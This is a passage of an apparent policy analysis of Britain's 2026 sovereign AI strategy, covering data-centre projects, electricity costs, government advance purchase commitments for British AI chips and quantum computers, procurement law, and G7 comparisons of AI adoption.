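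One of them was Stargate UK, a plan by OpenAI, Nvidia and the British AI processor rental company Nscale to provide local computing power for uses such as public services and national security. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK*, from September 2025, offered less than the publicity suggested. OpenAI would "explore" using up to 8,000 processors in early 2026 and could increase that to 31,000 later. The only site it named was Cobalt Park in the North East Growth Zone, where Computer Weekly puts existing data centre capacity at about 35 megawatts.

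On 9 April, three weeks after Reeves's lecture, OpenAI paused Stargate UK. It said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" were right (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). Bloomberg also noted that OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before selling shares to the public, so the cost of British electricity may not have been the only reason. In July the *Guardian* found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, 2026). OpenAI had not announced a restart by early December.

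Nscale's other large project is a £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, which was due to open in 2027. It has no confirmed customer and not enough power. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft, the only customer announced for the site, had pulled out and declined to comment. Nscale had learned that the grid could not supply enough electricity until the 2030s. This delay could explain Microsoft's withdrawal, but neither company has confirmed that it does.

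Nscale says it is still committed to Loughton (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). It is also preparing a $3 billion share sale (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*). If foreign investors bought a large part of the company, its data centres would stay in Britain and British staff might still run them, but their ownership would change.

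Nebius looks more likely to deliver. It installed its first processors in Britain in November 2025, and Blackman reported that it promised in June to invest about £1.7 billion in three more sites. It aims to reach 65 megawatts in 2027, more than twice what the new AIRR machine will need at full size. Its customers already include Revolut, a financial company, and Prima Mente, one of the start-ups that won public computing time from the Sovereign AI unit.

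Nebius gives British customers an alternative to the big American cloud companies, which is useful if one of those companies fails or raises its prices. It provides much less protection against the American government, because it could not easily ignore pressure from Washington. It buys its processors from Nvidia, its shares trade in New York, and it sells computing power to American technology companies.

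AMD's promise of £2 billion over five years is harder to assess because AMD mainly sells chips and does not run data centres for the public. Its British projects include Zenith and Sunrise, a supercomputer for research on fusion energy and other subjects. British organisations can own and operate such machines, so AMD's presence fits the government's idea of control better than Nebius's does. It also means Britain isn't relying entirely on Nvidia, though an American export ban could cover both companies.

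### Five companies and 70% of the world's compute

*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* repeated her claim that five companies control 70% of global AI compute, and used it to argue for greater sovereign control. She did not name the companies or give a source. The executive summary of the *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published a day earlier, says only that global compute "remains highly concentrated". The 70% figure may come from the research group Epoch AI, which publishes estimates of who owns the world's AI chips. The five companies are probably Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

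The figure is plausible, but its meaning depends on how "control" is defined. Large companies own many of their processors and rent others. Blackman mentions a deal under which Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for data centre capacity. Google will control that capacity as far as its customers are concerned, but SpaceX owns the machines. An estimate would therefore assign the capacity to SpaceX if it were based on ownership and to Google if it were based on use.

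Britain cannot match these companies' spending. Google pays SpaceX about £690 million a month, so two months' payments nearly equal the cost of both of Britain's new supercomputers. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than $600 billion on capital projects in 2026. The roadmap's £2 billion, spread over about five years, is roughly a thousandth of that each year. Some of the companies' money goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but Britain could not match the rest either.

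A government can protect its essential services without matching Google's computing power. The University of Oxford estimates that Britain has sovereign control over only about 0.1% of the world's AI compute, which would be less worrying if it were enough to keep hospitals, courts and the armed forces working. The twentyfold target is for growth in research capacity, so it doesn't show how much computing power Britain would need to do this in an emergency.

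### Electricity prices and the wait for a connection

Data centres in Britain pay electricity prices that depend heavily on the price of gas. The most expensive power station needed to meet demand usually sets the wholesale price, and that station often burns gas. So when war in the Gulf pushes up gas prices, a data centre can pay more for electricity even if it stands beside a wind farm.

The sums are large. The Social Market Foundation's 2025 estimate for a 100-megawatt data centre implies the following annual bills at full power:

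| Site | Power | Annual electricity bill in Britain | Same site in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AIRR supercomputer, first phase | 10 MW | £23 million | £6 million |
| New AIRR supercomputer, complete | 30 MW | £68 million | £17 million |
| Nebius's British capacity in 2027 | 65 MW | £147 million | £37 million |

Over five years, the complete AIRR machine would use about £340 million of electricity, nearly as much as the government has set aside for its established hardware and data centre. A further one-fifth rise in electricity prices would add almost £14 million a year. DSIT's £750 million budget is for building the system, and the department says only that it may provide more money for running costs. The £750 million for Edinburgh includes electricity, so an unexpected rise in the bill would leave less for other things unless ministers increased the budget.

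The government knows about this risk. DSIT asked organisations that wanted to host the AIRR machine to describe their current electricity contracts and their exposure to future price changes. A host could buy power at a fixed price for several years, ideally from a wind farm or nuclear station whose costs do not depend on gas. This would protect the host from sudden price rises, but the seller would want a higher price for taking on the risk.

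Private companies can also put their machines in a cheaper country. In City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*, industry figures describe high industrial electricity prices as a major obstacle to building data centres in Britain. A company that has already built here can send some of its work abroad when British power becomes expensive. An energy shock might then make British customers more dependent on foreign data centres, even though Britain still had data centres of its own.

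A shortage of grid connections also delays data centres. A large data centre needs new substations and sometimes new power lines, and must wait its turn behind other projects. Until it is connected, having chips and customers is of little use. The developer of the Loughton site faces years of delay for this reason (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*). A developer could generate its own electricity from gas while it waits, but that would tie the site even more closely to the gas market.

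The Growth Zones are a sensible response, because they steer data centres towards places with more power. DSIT mentions a small local grid in Lanarkshire and the planned reactors in North Wales, but the reactors are unlikely to produce electricity before the 2030s. Cobalt Park has also shown that designating a zone does not guarantee that anyone will build there on time.

The public supercomputers should be easier to connect to the grid because they are much smaller than the largest private projects. But the AIRR's first phase still needs up to 10 megawatts by early 2028, and DSIT has asked for evidence that this power will be available. DSIT may therefore choose the host with the best electricity supply over the one with the best researchers.

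Domestic compute still has value. If gas prices double, the government can choose to pay the higher bill to keep an important supercomputer running, but it may be unable to buy back access to a machine abroad if a foreign supplier cuts it off. Building in Britain replaces some of the risk of losing access with a risk of higher costs, which is usually a good exchange for essential services but much less attractive for ordinary commercial work.

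### How much location is worth

The British state has powers over data centres in Britain that it could not use abroad. Courts can order a company to preserve data or keep a service running while they hear a dispute. In a serious enough emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make temporary regulations and even to requisition property. Foreign owners know that their buildings and many of their staff are within reach of these powers, which might make them reluctant to abandon British customers.

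The opposing argument is that these powers apply to the building but not to everything that makes it useful. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay, the head of AI at PA Consulting, said that domestic hosting, open-weight models and the ability to switch suppliers could give businesses considerable sovereignty. But if the most capable models remained under foreign control, he said, businesses might have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". The distinction is a good one, although PA Consulting would benefit from the larger sovereign AI programme it has called for.

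The main weakness of foreign-run data centres in the first days of a crisis is that the government might be unable to keep them running. A cloud company may manage its British machines from another country, and its customers' work may depend on software and passwords held there. If ministers seized the building, there might be nobody inside who could restore the service. University staff already run the machines at Bristol and Edinburgh, so a government would not have to take over the machines before using them.

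Chips become the bigger problem when the machines need replacing. In its original notice for the Edinburgh machine, UKRI planned a five-year contract with an option to extend it to seven. If the United States banned chip sales to Britain soon after the machine opened, researchers could probably use it for most of that time, though they might lose software updates and run short of spare parts. Britain would then need a replacement from somewhere else. A few years is long enough to redesign important services or negotiate an end to the ban, but not to build an advanced chip industry from nothing.

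The case for putting machines in Britain is therefore strongest when a British organisation also owns or operates them. On its own, location protects against a broken undersea cable or a foreign power cut, and gives ministers legal powers that might be slow to take effect.

In return for cheaper power and easier planning, the government could, for example, ask private data centres in Growth Zones to reserve a share of their capacity for essential services in an emergency, and to employ enough people in Britain to run that capacity without help from abroad. Developers would want payment for keeping it available, and ministers may be reluctant to add conditions after OpenAI's pause and Microsoft's departure from Loughton. But a data centre that Britain could not use in a crisis would do little for the resilience Reeves wanted.

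## Government as first customer for British chips and quantum computers

A British chip company with state shareholders and free time on a public supercomputer can still fail if nobody buys its first product. Since November 2025 ministers have offered to be that first buyer. They have set aside £400 million for new kinds of AI chip, up to £1 billion for quantum computers and £180 million for other AI products. By early December 2026 they had announced awards worth about £290 million, mostly for machines that the winners have not finished building.

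### How an advance market commitment works

A research grant covers a company's costs whether or not the research leads to a product. With an advance market commitment, government pays for a result instead. It promises to buy a product before it exists, on condition that it meets a set standard. The UK government treats such promises as binding and agrees the technical specification beforehand. For an AI chip, the process runs roughly like this:

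1. Officials describe what they need in measurable terms, such as how fast a chip must run a particular model and how much electricity it may use.
2. The government commits a sum of money, which it must pay if a company meets the standard.
3. Companies compete for contracts with their designs or prototypes.
4. The winners use their contracts to raise private money, hire engineers and pay a factory for the first batch.
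5. They deliver the hardware and officials test it. If it fails, the government does not have to buy it.
6. If it works, other customers can see it running and may place larger orders.

Britain helped pioneer the method with vaccines. In 2009 it was one of six donors behind a $1.5 billion commitment to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which kills many young children in poor countries. Manufacturers could make such vaccines but doubted that these countries would pay enough to justify new factories. According to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, the chip scheme copied the government's purchases of Covid-19 vaccines. Kendall announced the scheme in November 2025 with £100 million. She accepted that this "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in the United States and China, but argued that Britain was showing leadership in areas where it could be world-leading.

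Chip companies need a first customer more than software companies do. A software company can release a rough version and fix what users dislike within days. A chip designer has to spend tens or hundreds of millions of pounds and then wait months for a factory to produce the first batch, and a serious mistake means paying for another batch. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* describes a "valley of death" in which companies run out of money between a promising idea and a product on sale.

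Large customers add to the problem because they want to see a chip doing real work at scale before they order it, and the company cannot build at that scale without an order. A government order would have helped Graphcore more than another funding round. *Scaling Compute*, from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, argues that newcomers have no open platform on which to show their hardware because large, closed systems dominate. ARIA and the business department are spending £70 million on a testbed to provide one.

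Vaccines are easier to specify than chips, though. A vaccine that protected children in 2009 still protected them three years later, whereas a chip has to compete with rivals that improve every year. A standard that looks demanding when officials write it may be ordinary by the time the hardware arrives. If they set it too low, the state buys outdated chips, but if they set it too high, investors may doubt that a start-up can meet it, in which case the promise will not help the company raise money.

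### What the AI Hardware Plan pays for

Kendall expanded the chip commitment to £150 million in June 2026, as part of the AI Hardware Plan. The plan covers four groups of products:

- processors that train and run AI models;
- optical links and other parts that move and store data;
- sensors, such as the cameras and radar in robots and self-driving cars;
- power electronics, which waste less energy in supplying all of these.

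Ministers are betting mainly on inference, which means running a model after training. They expect buyers to move from general-purpose processors towards chips designed for particular jobs, which would give new companies an opening they have lacked because of Nvidia's dominance.

| Item in the plan | Amount |
|---|---|
| New AIRR supercomputer: established hardware, data centre and infrastructure | £350 million |
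| New AIRR supercomputer: specialised hardware for the second phase | £250 million |
| New AIRR supercomputer: advance market commitment | £150 million |
| British Business Bank investment in a chip venture fund | Up to £150 million |
| Innovation programme, including at least £20 million for the ARIA testbed | £120 million |
| Skills | £80 million |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million |

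These items add up to £1,118 million. Ministers described the plan as "over £1.1 billion" of public and private investment, but public commitments alone account for all of it. Two thirds of the money is for the AIRR supercomputer, and only £400 million, just over a third, is for buying the new kinds of chip the plan promotes.

The venture fund would be the British Business Bank's largest ever fund investment, subject to final checks and negotiations. The bank chose an American manager, Playground Global, whose partners include Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel. Playground will open an office in Britain and invest in hardware companies there. Few British investors know the chip industry as well, but as a Silicon Valley firm, Playground also knows the American companies most likely to buy a successful British start-up.

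The plan does not include an advanced chip factory, which can cost $20 billion (about £15 billion) or more, over 13 times the cost of the whole plan. Ministers want the UK Semiconductor Centre to build a network of trusted manufacturers for British designers to use, and do not intend to copy every part of the supply chain. They also expect the industry to be short of 10,400 workers by 2030 if it grows by 7% a year. An increase in student bursaries from 300 to 500 a year will help, but it is small compared with that shortage.

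Healey's AI package in October added money for chip design in Edinburgh. The city has long experience of this work, but foreign companies have bought some of the businesses it produced. Wolfson Microelectronics, founded there in 1984, designed audio chips for early iPods before the American company Cirrus Logic bought it in 2014.

### The contracts with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai

Ministers planned to award the chip contracts in the summer of 2026 but did not announce them until 6 December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) names three winners, which will share £146.8 million.

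Fractile, which works in London and Bristol, wants to reduce the time and energy AI systems spend moving data. In an ordinary system, the processor constantly fetches a model's parameters from separate memory chips. Fractile is designing hardware that does more of the calculation where the data is stored, along with the software and systems to use it. Its chief executive, Walter Goodwin, said the contract would give researchers and public bodies such as AISI access to very powerful AI processing.

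OLIX is developing a range of inference chips, each for a specific part of the process, according to Telecompaper's *AI chip start-up Olix wins equity investment from Sovereign AI fund*. This approach is technically sound because a single chip has to compromise between calculation speed and fast memory. A model can process many words of a long question at once, so calculation speed matters most at that stage. It then generates the answer one piece of text at a time, which depends more on fast memory.

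Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, makes technology that calculates with light instead of electrons. The beams pass through three-dimensional space, which lets many calculations happen in parallel and should use much less energy. Lumai will supply its Iris servers. Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* reports that ARIA has also agreed to install Lumai's technology in its testbed. Researchers may therefore be able to find faults before the larger installation.

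All three companies must produce hardware that outperforms the best now available. The hardware will go into the first phase of the new AIRR machine, which DSIT expected to open in early 2028. That leaves little more than a year for delivery and testing. How the contracts measure performance matters because a British chip could beat the best hardware of 2026 and still be behind when researchers first use it in 2028. Nvidia usually releases a new generation of processors every year or so.

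Energy efficiency may be a better test than speed, given the price of British electricity. A chip that did the same work with half the power would save money for as long as it ran, even if an American chip were somewhat faster.

An equal split would give each company about £49 million. That is less than a tenth of what Fractile raised from investors in November, so Fractile has more to gain from a demanding customer than from the payment. The money is likely to matter much more to Lumai, which announced a funding round of just over $10 million in 2025. Lumai welcomed the original £100 million commitment in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025), a year before it won a share.

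Ministers expect the contracts to create 450 jobs in Britain. But the most advanced processors will almost certainly come from factories abroad, most likely TSMC's in Taiwan. Companies could assemble and test servers in Britain, and specialist British manufacturers might supply some of Lumai's optical parts.

Chip designers also need specialised software, and most of it comes from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and from Siemens, whose chip-design business is largely in the United States. In May 2025 the US government ordered all three to stop supplying this software to China, then lifted the restriction several weeks later. A similar order against Britain seems unlikely, but it would stop British companies designing their next chips long before the existing ones wore out. The contracts could therefore reduce Britain's dependence on Nvidia without reducing its dependence on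 Taiwan and the United States.

### Five per cent of a trillion dollars

Kendall hoped Britain would win 5% of the AI chip market, which would be worth $50 billion a year if the whole market were worth $1 trillion. The size of the market, the share Britain could win and what counts as "British" revenue are all open to question.

Official documents differ on what the trillion dollars covers. The June press release used the figure for AI chips, but the plan published the same day used it for the entire semiconductor industry in 2030, including chips for phones and cars. If AI chips made up half of that industry, a 5% share would be worth $25 billion. Yet demand has since grown so quickly that Kendall's larger figure looks plausible. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, or more than $460 billion at an annual rate. If its sales grew by 30% a year, the rate the plan gives for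 the AI chip industry, Nvidia's annual revenue alone would pass $1 trillion in about three years.

The British share is much harder to justify. A study the government published alongside the plan put the revenue of Britain's whole semiconductor sector at £10.6 billion in 2024/25. It forecast about £14 billion in 2030, or about £17 billion if growth was high. Kendall's $50 billion is roughly £37 billion, so she hoped British AI chips alone would soon earn more than twice the high-growth forecast for the whole sector. For that to happen, at least one British company, and probably several, would have to become a major world supplier.

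Arm is the most likely candidate. It has mostly sold licences for its designs, which brought in about $4 billion in the year to March 2025, but it has begun to produce its own processor for AI agents. Selling finished chips brings in far more revenue than licensing. However, much of the extra money would go to the factories and memory makers that supply the parts, nearly all of them in Asia, and the profits would go mainly to Arm's majority owner, SoftBank. Britain's share of world revenue could therefore rise quickly while its income and its control over supply rose much less.

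### The promise to buy quantum computers

In March, ministers said in *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* that Britain would be the first country to commit to rolling out quantum computers at scale. But according to *Contracts for Innovation*, the UK government notice that opened the competition for the ProQure purchasing programme ten days later, the first phase pays for research and does not involve buying a machine. Companies that take part have no automatic right to compete for later orders.

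| Stage | Money | Timetable | What companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Up to £14 million per contract | Planned for October 2026 to September 2028 | Improve their systems and open a working testbed by July 2028 |
| Phase 2 | Up to £75 million per contract | After phase 1, by invitation | Build a complete machine and prepare for production |
| Purchase | Up to £1 billion | After 2030 | Compete to supply large quantum computers |

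The National Quantum Computing Centre will lead the technical evaluation. Each testbed must let outside users run programs on the machine, so the centre can compare the companies' claims with what their hardware does. This comparison is useful because companies are building quantum computers in different ways, using light, silicon or individual atoms, and nobody knows which will work best. The government can fund several approaches cheaply before choosing among them.

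On 5 December the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the first awards in *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation* (2026). Eleven UK-based companies will share more than £140 million, an average of almost £13 million each. They include Aegiq in Sheffield, which uses light, and Quantum Motion in London, which uses silicon. ORCA will connect its system to Britain's supercomputer network so that researchers and businesses can try it.

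The programme is already late. Officials planned to award contracts in September and start work on 1 October, but EconoTimes' *Britain Chooses Quantinuum for Experimental Trapped-Ion Quantum Platform* (2026) reported in December that the final contracts were still pending. The published rules require projects to last at least 18 months and finish by the end of September 2028, so they must start by April 2027.

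The size of the final order is also uncertain. The competition notice reserves up to £1 billion for buying machines after 2030, but Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation* (2026), a presentation for applicants, gives the same figure for the whole programme. If the £1 billion covers everything, the first phase has already used £140 million of it, and taking all eleven companies through the second phase at the maximum price would cost another £825 million, leaving almost nothing for buying machines.

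ProQure is a weaker promise than the commitment to buy chips. The government has not yet published a performance standard that would oblige it to buy a quantum computer. The next general election must take place by August 2029, before any of the large orders, and a new government could decline to place them, so private investors will probably value the promise at well below £1 billion. The official goal of a British quantum computer capable of a trillion operations by 2035 also leaves little time to choose, order and build a machine after 2030.

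### Oxford Ionics and the meaning of "UK company"

Reeves wanted the government to buy from the first UK companies to succeed. Oxford Ionics would once have been an obvious candidate. Two physicists from the University of Oxford founded it in 2019 to build quantum computers from trapped ions, which are charged atoms held above a chip. In 2024 it won a £6 million contract to supply a machine to the National Quantum Computing Centre. The following year the American company IonQ agreed to buy it for $1.075 billion, almost entirely in IonQ shares. The British government cleared the sale in September 2025.

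The work stayed in Britain after the sale. The founders joined IonQ, which planned to expand in Oxford, and the deal gave the business access to much more capital. But an American board now decides where to build the machines and whom to supply. British universities had trained the founders and the state had been an early customer, but neither gave Britain a say in those decisions.

PostQuantum, a specialist website, notes that IonQ is installing a machine at Cambridge with 256 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. IonQ said at the time of the takeover that the combined company would build machines of that size by 2026, so Cambridge is probably getting Oxford technology from an American supplier. PostQuantum also asks how much of ProQure's money will go to British companies and how much to foreign hardware makers.

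ProQure's rules govern where the work happens, not who owns the company. A foreign applicant must plan to set up in Britain or find a British partner, and most of the work must take place in Britain. Applicants must also show that they can maintain a complete system in the country, develop suppliers there and use the results freely. IonQ could meet these conditions through its Oxford business.

Quantinuum, one of the winners, shows how broad the term "UK-based" can be. It announced its award from London but is listed on Nasdaq in New York (Quantinuum, 2026). The American industrial group Honeywell created it in 2021 by merging its own quantum business with Cambridge Quantum, a British software company. Its existing machines come mainly from Colorado. For ProQure, it will set up a trapped-ion testbed in Britain and work with two Cambridge companies, Nu Quantum and Riverlane, that specialise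 in connecting quantum processors and correcting their errors.

The broad definition is sensible for a research programme, because excluding Quantinuum would deny Britain some of the best technology and its Cambridge partners an important customer. The definition makes less sense for the eventual order if the aim is control. A machine in Oxfordshire that only engineers from Colorado can repair is vulnerable to an American export ban. The United States has controlled exports of advanced quantum computers since 2024, though with easier terms for close allies. Before it spends £1 billion, the government could require every supplier to train British staff to run the machine, keep spare parts in the country and deposit its designs there. Those conditions would protect Britain better than a rule about shareholders' nationality, because ownership can change quickly.

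### What quantum computing does for AI

Quantum computing has almost no effect on Britain's AI dependence today. If the United States cut off access to Nvidia's chips or Anthropic's models, a British quantum computer could not replace either. It would also need conventional processors to correct its frequent errors.

Quantum computing and AI may become more closely connected. DSIT is considering a quantum module for the new AIRR supercomputer, and quantum machines might one day produce accurate molecular data for training AI models. But these are research uses and will not change who supplies AI to hospitals or banks.

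A better reason to buy quantum computers is that no country dominates the technology yet. Building a position in AI chips would have been much cheaper for Britain twenty years ago than it is now. If quantum computing becomes important, early orders might keep Britain from depending on foreign suppliers as it does for AI chips. But the government's estimate that quantum computing could be worth £212 billion to the economy is a poor guide to how likely that is. PostQuantum calls the figure "aspirational, not analytical" because it assumes large benefits in more industries than the evidence supports.

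### Buying British within the rules

Reeves promised that government would not be "agnostic" about who makes things, but the law makes this promise hard to keep. Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies must generally treat suppliers fairly and may not discriminate against those from countries with which Britain has a procurement agreement. The most important such agreement is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members include the United States, the European Union and Japan. When it covers a contract, British officials cannot mark down a bid because the supplier is American.

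They have two main ways round this. One is an exemption for research and development, which ProQure uses. That is why at least half of each contract must pay for research, and why the rules exclude producing machines in quantity or recovering past development costs. Similarly, the international agreement lets governments order a prototype without an open tender, but doesn't let them treat ordinary production as research. A £1 billion purchase of finished quantum computers would be hard to justify as research.

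Ministers can also exempt a contract when they decide that national security requires it, as UKRI did for the Edinburgh supercomputer. The international agreement has a security exception too. The case for using it is strong for software that soldiers use in battle but weaker for a computer that mainly serves university researchers, unless ministers can explain what harm buying a foreign one would cause. In July Reeves included AI among the industries where government could buy British on security grounds, which gave departments political support but did not change the agreement.

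If Britain uses the exception too freely, other governments could copy its reasoning to exclude British companies, which benefit from the same agreement when they bid for public contracts abroad. The United States might also retaliate, as it has already held up technology cooperation over unrelated trade disputes.

Officials can favour local suppliers less overtly by dividing a large contract into pieces that small companies can manage, or by dropping the requirements for high turnover and cash reserves that often exclude them. The Sovereign AI unit took this approach in August 2026, when it opened a £100 million procurement scheme for British start-ups. According to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, companies can receive some of the money upfront and keep the intellectual property they create. The scheme is for products that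 work as demonstrations but still need a real customer.

It began with four challenges: making the NHS more productive, using computing power more efficiently, connecting AI to defence systems, and testing the security of AI agents. A public body backs each challenge and could become a long-term buyer. In its description of the defence challenge, Sovereign AI admits to "critical gaps" in running AI on equipment at the front, away from any data centre.

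The first two awards total £5.1 million. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) describes a £3.1 million contract for Arondite, whose Cobalt software already helps the Royal Navy and army units coordinate missions. Arondite will make it possible to replace one supplier's AI model with another's without rebuilding the systems around it. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to give government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure. It hopes to halve the cost of each unit of AI output.

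These small contracts address dependence more directly than the quantum programme or most of the chip spending. If an American company withdrew its model, the armed forces could switch to another, and civil servants would have a model that no supplier could turn off. Both companies still have to show that their products work at scale. The two awards amount to less than 3% of the scheme, which the Cabinet Office now values at £180 million. The £80 million increase probably explains why the Treasury and the Cabinet Office gave different totals for Sovereign AI's autumn top-up.

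### Weak products and useful footholds

Britain has already tried guaranteeing orders to a national computer company. The government helped to create International Computers Limited (ICL) in 1968 as a rival to IBM, and through the 1970s it usually bought large computers from ICL without considering other bids. ICL never became a strong competitor abroad. It needed a government rescue in 1981, and the Japanese company Fujitsu bought most of it in 1990.

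The American experience was more encouraging. In the early 1960s, military and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made. The chips were expensive, but they had to meet strict standards for missiles and spacecraft. Manufacturers learned to make them more reliably and cheaply by filling these large orders. By the end of the decade, most sales were to private customers.

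The chip commitment looks more like the American example in one respect, because companies are paid only if they beat the best existing hardware. The government has also limited its potential losses, since the £150 million is a fifth of the AIRR machine's budget and established processors will do the general-purpose work if the new ones disappoint. The larger danger is that the chips work but few people use them. Most AI software runs easily on Nvidia's processors, and researchers with a deadline may not want to rewrite theirs for three unfamiliar systems.

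The British government's orders are smaller than those in the American example. A company will not learn to manufacture cheaply from one order for a research computer, and the further £250 million will only partly make up for that. The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme could be a far more important customer, since the government plans to buy several billion pounds' worth of cloud services through it. Ministers have said that British chip companies will have opportunities to supply the programme, but investors value a signed order much more than a chance to bid.

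Even a commercial success might not give Britain the foothold it wants, because data centres could return to Nvidia if supplies of Fractile or OLIX chips stopped. Other parts of the plan might produce something harder to replace, such as CHERI, a security technology that Cambridge researchers developed with the American institute SRI. CHERI builds protection against common memory errors into the processor. If manufacturers adopted it widely, they would have a reason to keep working with the British engineers who understand it best. But an open technology spreads because anyone can use it, so Britain would gain expertise and goodwill but could not cut others off.

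Paying somewhat more for a British product is easiest to defend when losing foreign supply would do serious harm and the British product would keep working. By that test, a modest premium for Doubleword's service is good insurance. Paying a large premium for a slower research chip made in Taiwan is mainly industrial policy, though the jobs and skills it brings may still make it worthwhile. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, presented both December hardware announcements in terms of jobs and skills.

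The state could also write guarantees of continued supply after a takeover into its contracts, since a first customer has more bargaining power than a small shareholder. Such terms would cost money and might put off some bidders, but they would have been useful when the National Quantum Computing Centre ordered its machine from Oxford Ionics, a year before the company agreed to sell itself to IonQ.

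## The adoption pledge and reliance on American suppliers

Reeves promised that Britain would be the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. On the available figures, it is ahead of most of the group but not yet first. The government can try to buy British chips, but most organisations that adopt AI will buy whatever works best today, which usually means American models and cloud services. The quickest way to catch the leader is therefore to use more American products, which would make Britain more dependent on them.

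### How to measure the fastest adoption

The Treasury announced the pledge in March in *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, but set no measure or deadline. The measured level of adoption depends heavily on whether the government counts people, workers or businesses.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) is the fullest recent comparison of individuals' AI use across countries. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, based on anonymous data from its own software, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The report does not list Japan among the top 25 countries, but 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the next update, includes the Japanese figure.

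| Country | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 3.8 |
| United Kingdom | 38.9% | 42.2% | 3.3 |
| Canada | 35.0% | 37.3% | 2.3 |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 3.0 |
| Germany | 28.6% | 31.1% | 2.5 |
| Italy | 27.8% | 30.2% | 2.4 |
| Japan | About 19% | 22.5% | 3.4 |

Britain ranks second by level of AI adoption and third by gain. It does worse in proportional growth, with the number of users rising by about 8.5%, compared with almost 18% in Japan and nearly 11% in the United States. Countries that start late find it easier to grow quickly, so it is probably fairest to read the pledge as referring to the level of adoption.

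On that reading, Britain has to overtake France. The gap widened from 5.1 to 5.6 points, and 5.6 points is about 2.4 million British people. France then reached 49.6% in the second quarter, according to *La France vient de progresser sur le classement mondial de l’IA* (Rakt, 2026). If France kept gaining 1.8 points a quarter, Britain would need to gain about 3.2 points a quarter to draw level by March 2027.

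In these figures, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an engineer who uses one all day. The ranking is different for use at work. The ONS, Britain's official statistics office, cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with 36% in Britain and smaller shares in France, Germany and Italy. By that measure, Britain has to overtake the United States to meet the pledge.

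AI adoption is hardest to compare among businesses. The ONS found that 35% of British firms with at least ten employees used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI had risen from 16% to 32% in a year. The ONS also cites a survey of senior executives that puts British adoption at 71% and American adoption at 78%. Executives tend to count any use in the company, and surveys that include more large firms get higher figures.

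No official ranking compares AI adoption by businesses across the G7. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) found that national surveys differ in their questions, dates and coverage of industries and small firms. British data were so hard to reconcile with the rest that the economists estimated the British adoption rate from the country's skills, digital infrastructure and mix of industries.

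A count of adopters also doesn't measure how much they use AI. Only 10% of the ONS's adopters with at least ten staff used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all firms that size. The average adopter used 1.6 types of AI technology, only slightly more than the 1.4 in late 2023. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

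Ministers know that Britain is not yet first in AI adoption. In the *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), the UK government judged business adoption to be comparable with Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium, and placed Britain among the top 10 to 15 countries for individual use. It also argued that the real gains come from "deep adoption", in which firms redesign their work around AI. On that view, extensive use by businesses would be a better test of the pledge than the number of people who have tried a chatbot, but somebody would have to collect the data in the same way in all seven countries.

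### The Adoption Summit and the OECD estimate

Reeves returned to the pledge at the AI Adoption Summit on 8 June. techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) describes the event as a deliberate shift from ambition to adoption. Reeves identified three barriers: poor access to data, uncertainty about regulation, and difficulty turning inventions into products. Ministers published adoption plans for several industries, written by business leaders the government calls AI Champions. Reeves also launched an advisory AI Growth Lab, where regulators will explain how existing rules apply to new uses of AI, starting with legal services.

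The government committed more than £200 million to AI adoption. Half is for grants that let businesses test tools from British AI companies in their everyday operations. These grants do more than any other part of the package to connect adoption with sovereignty, although a British tool may still run on an American model. The rest includes £20 million for an alliance of employers, unions and training providers that will try to protect entry-level jobs.

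Reeves based her economic case on an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

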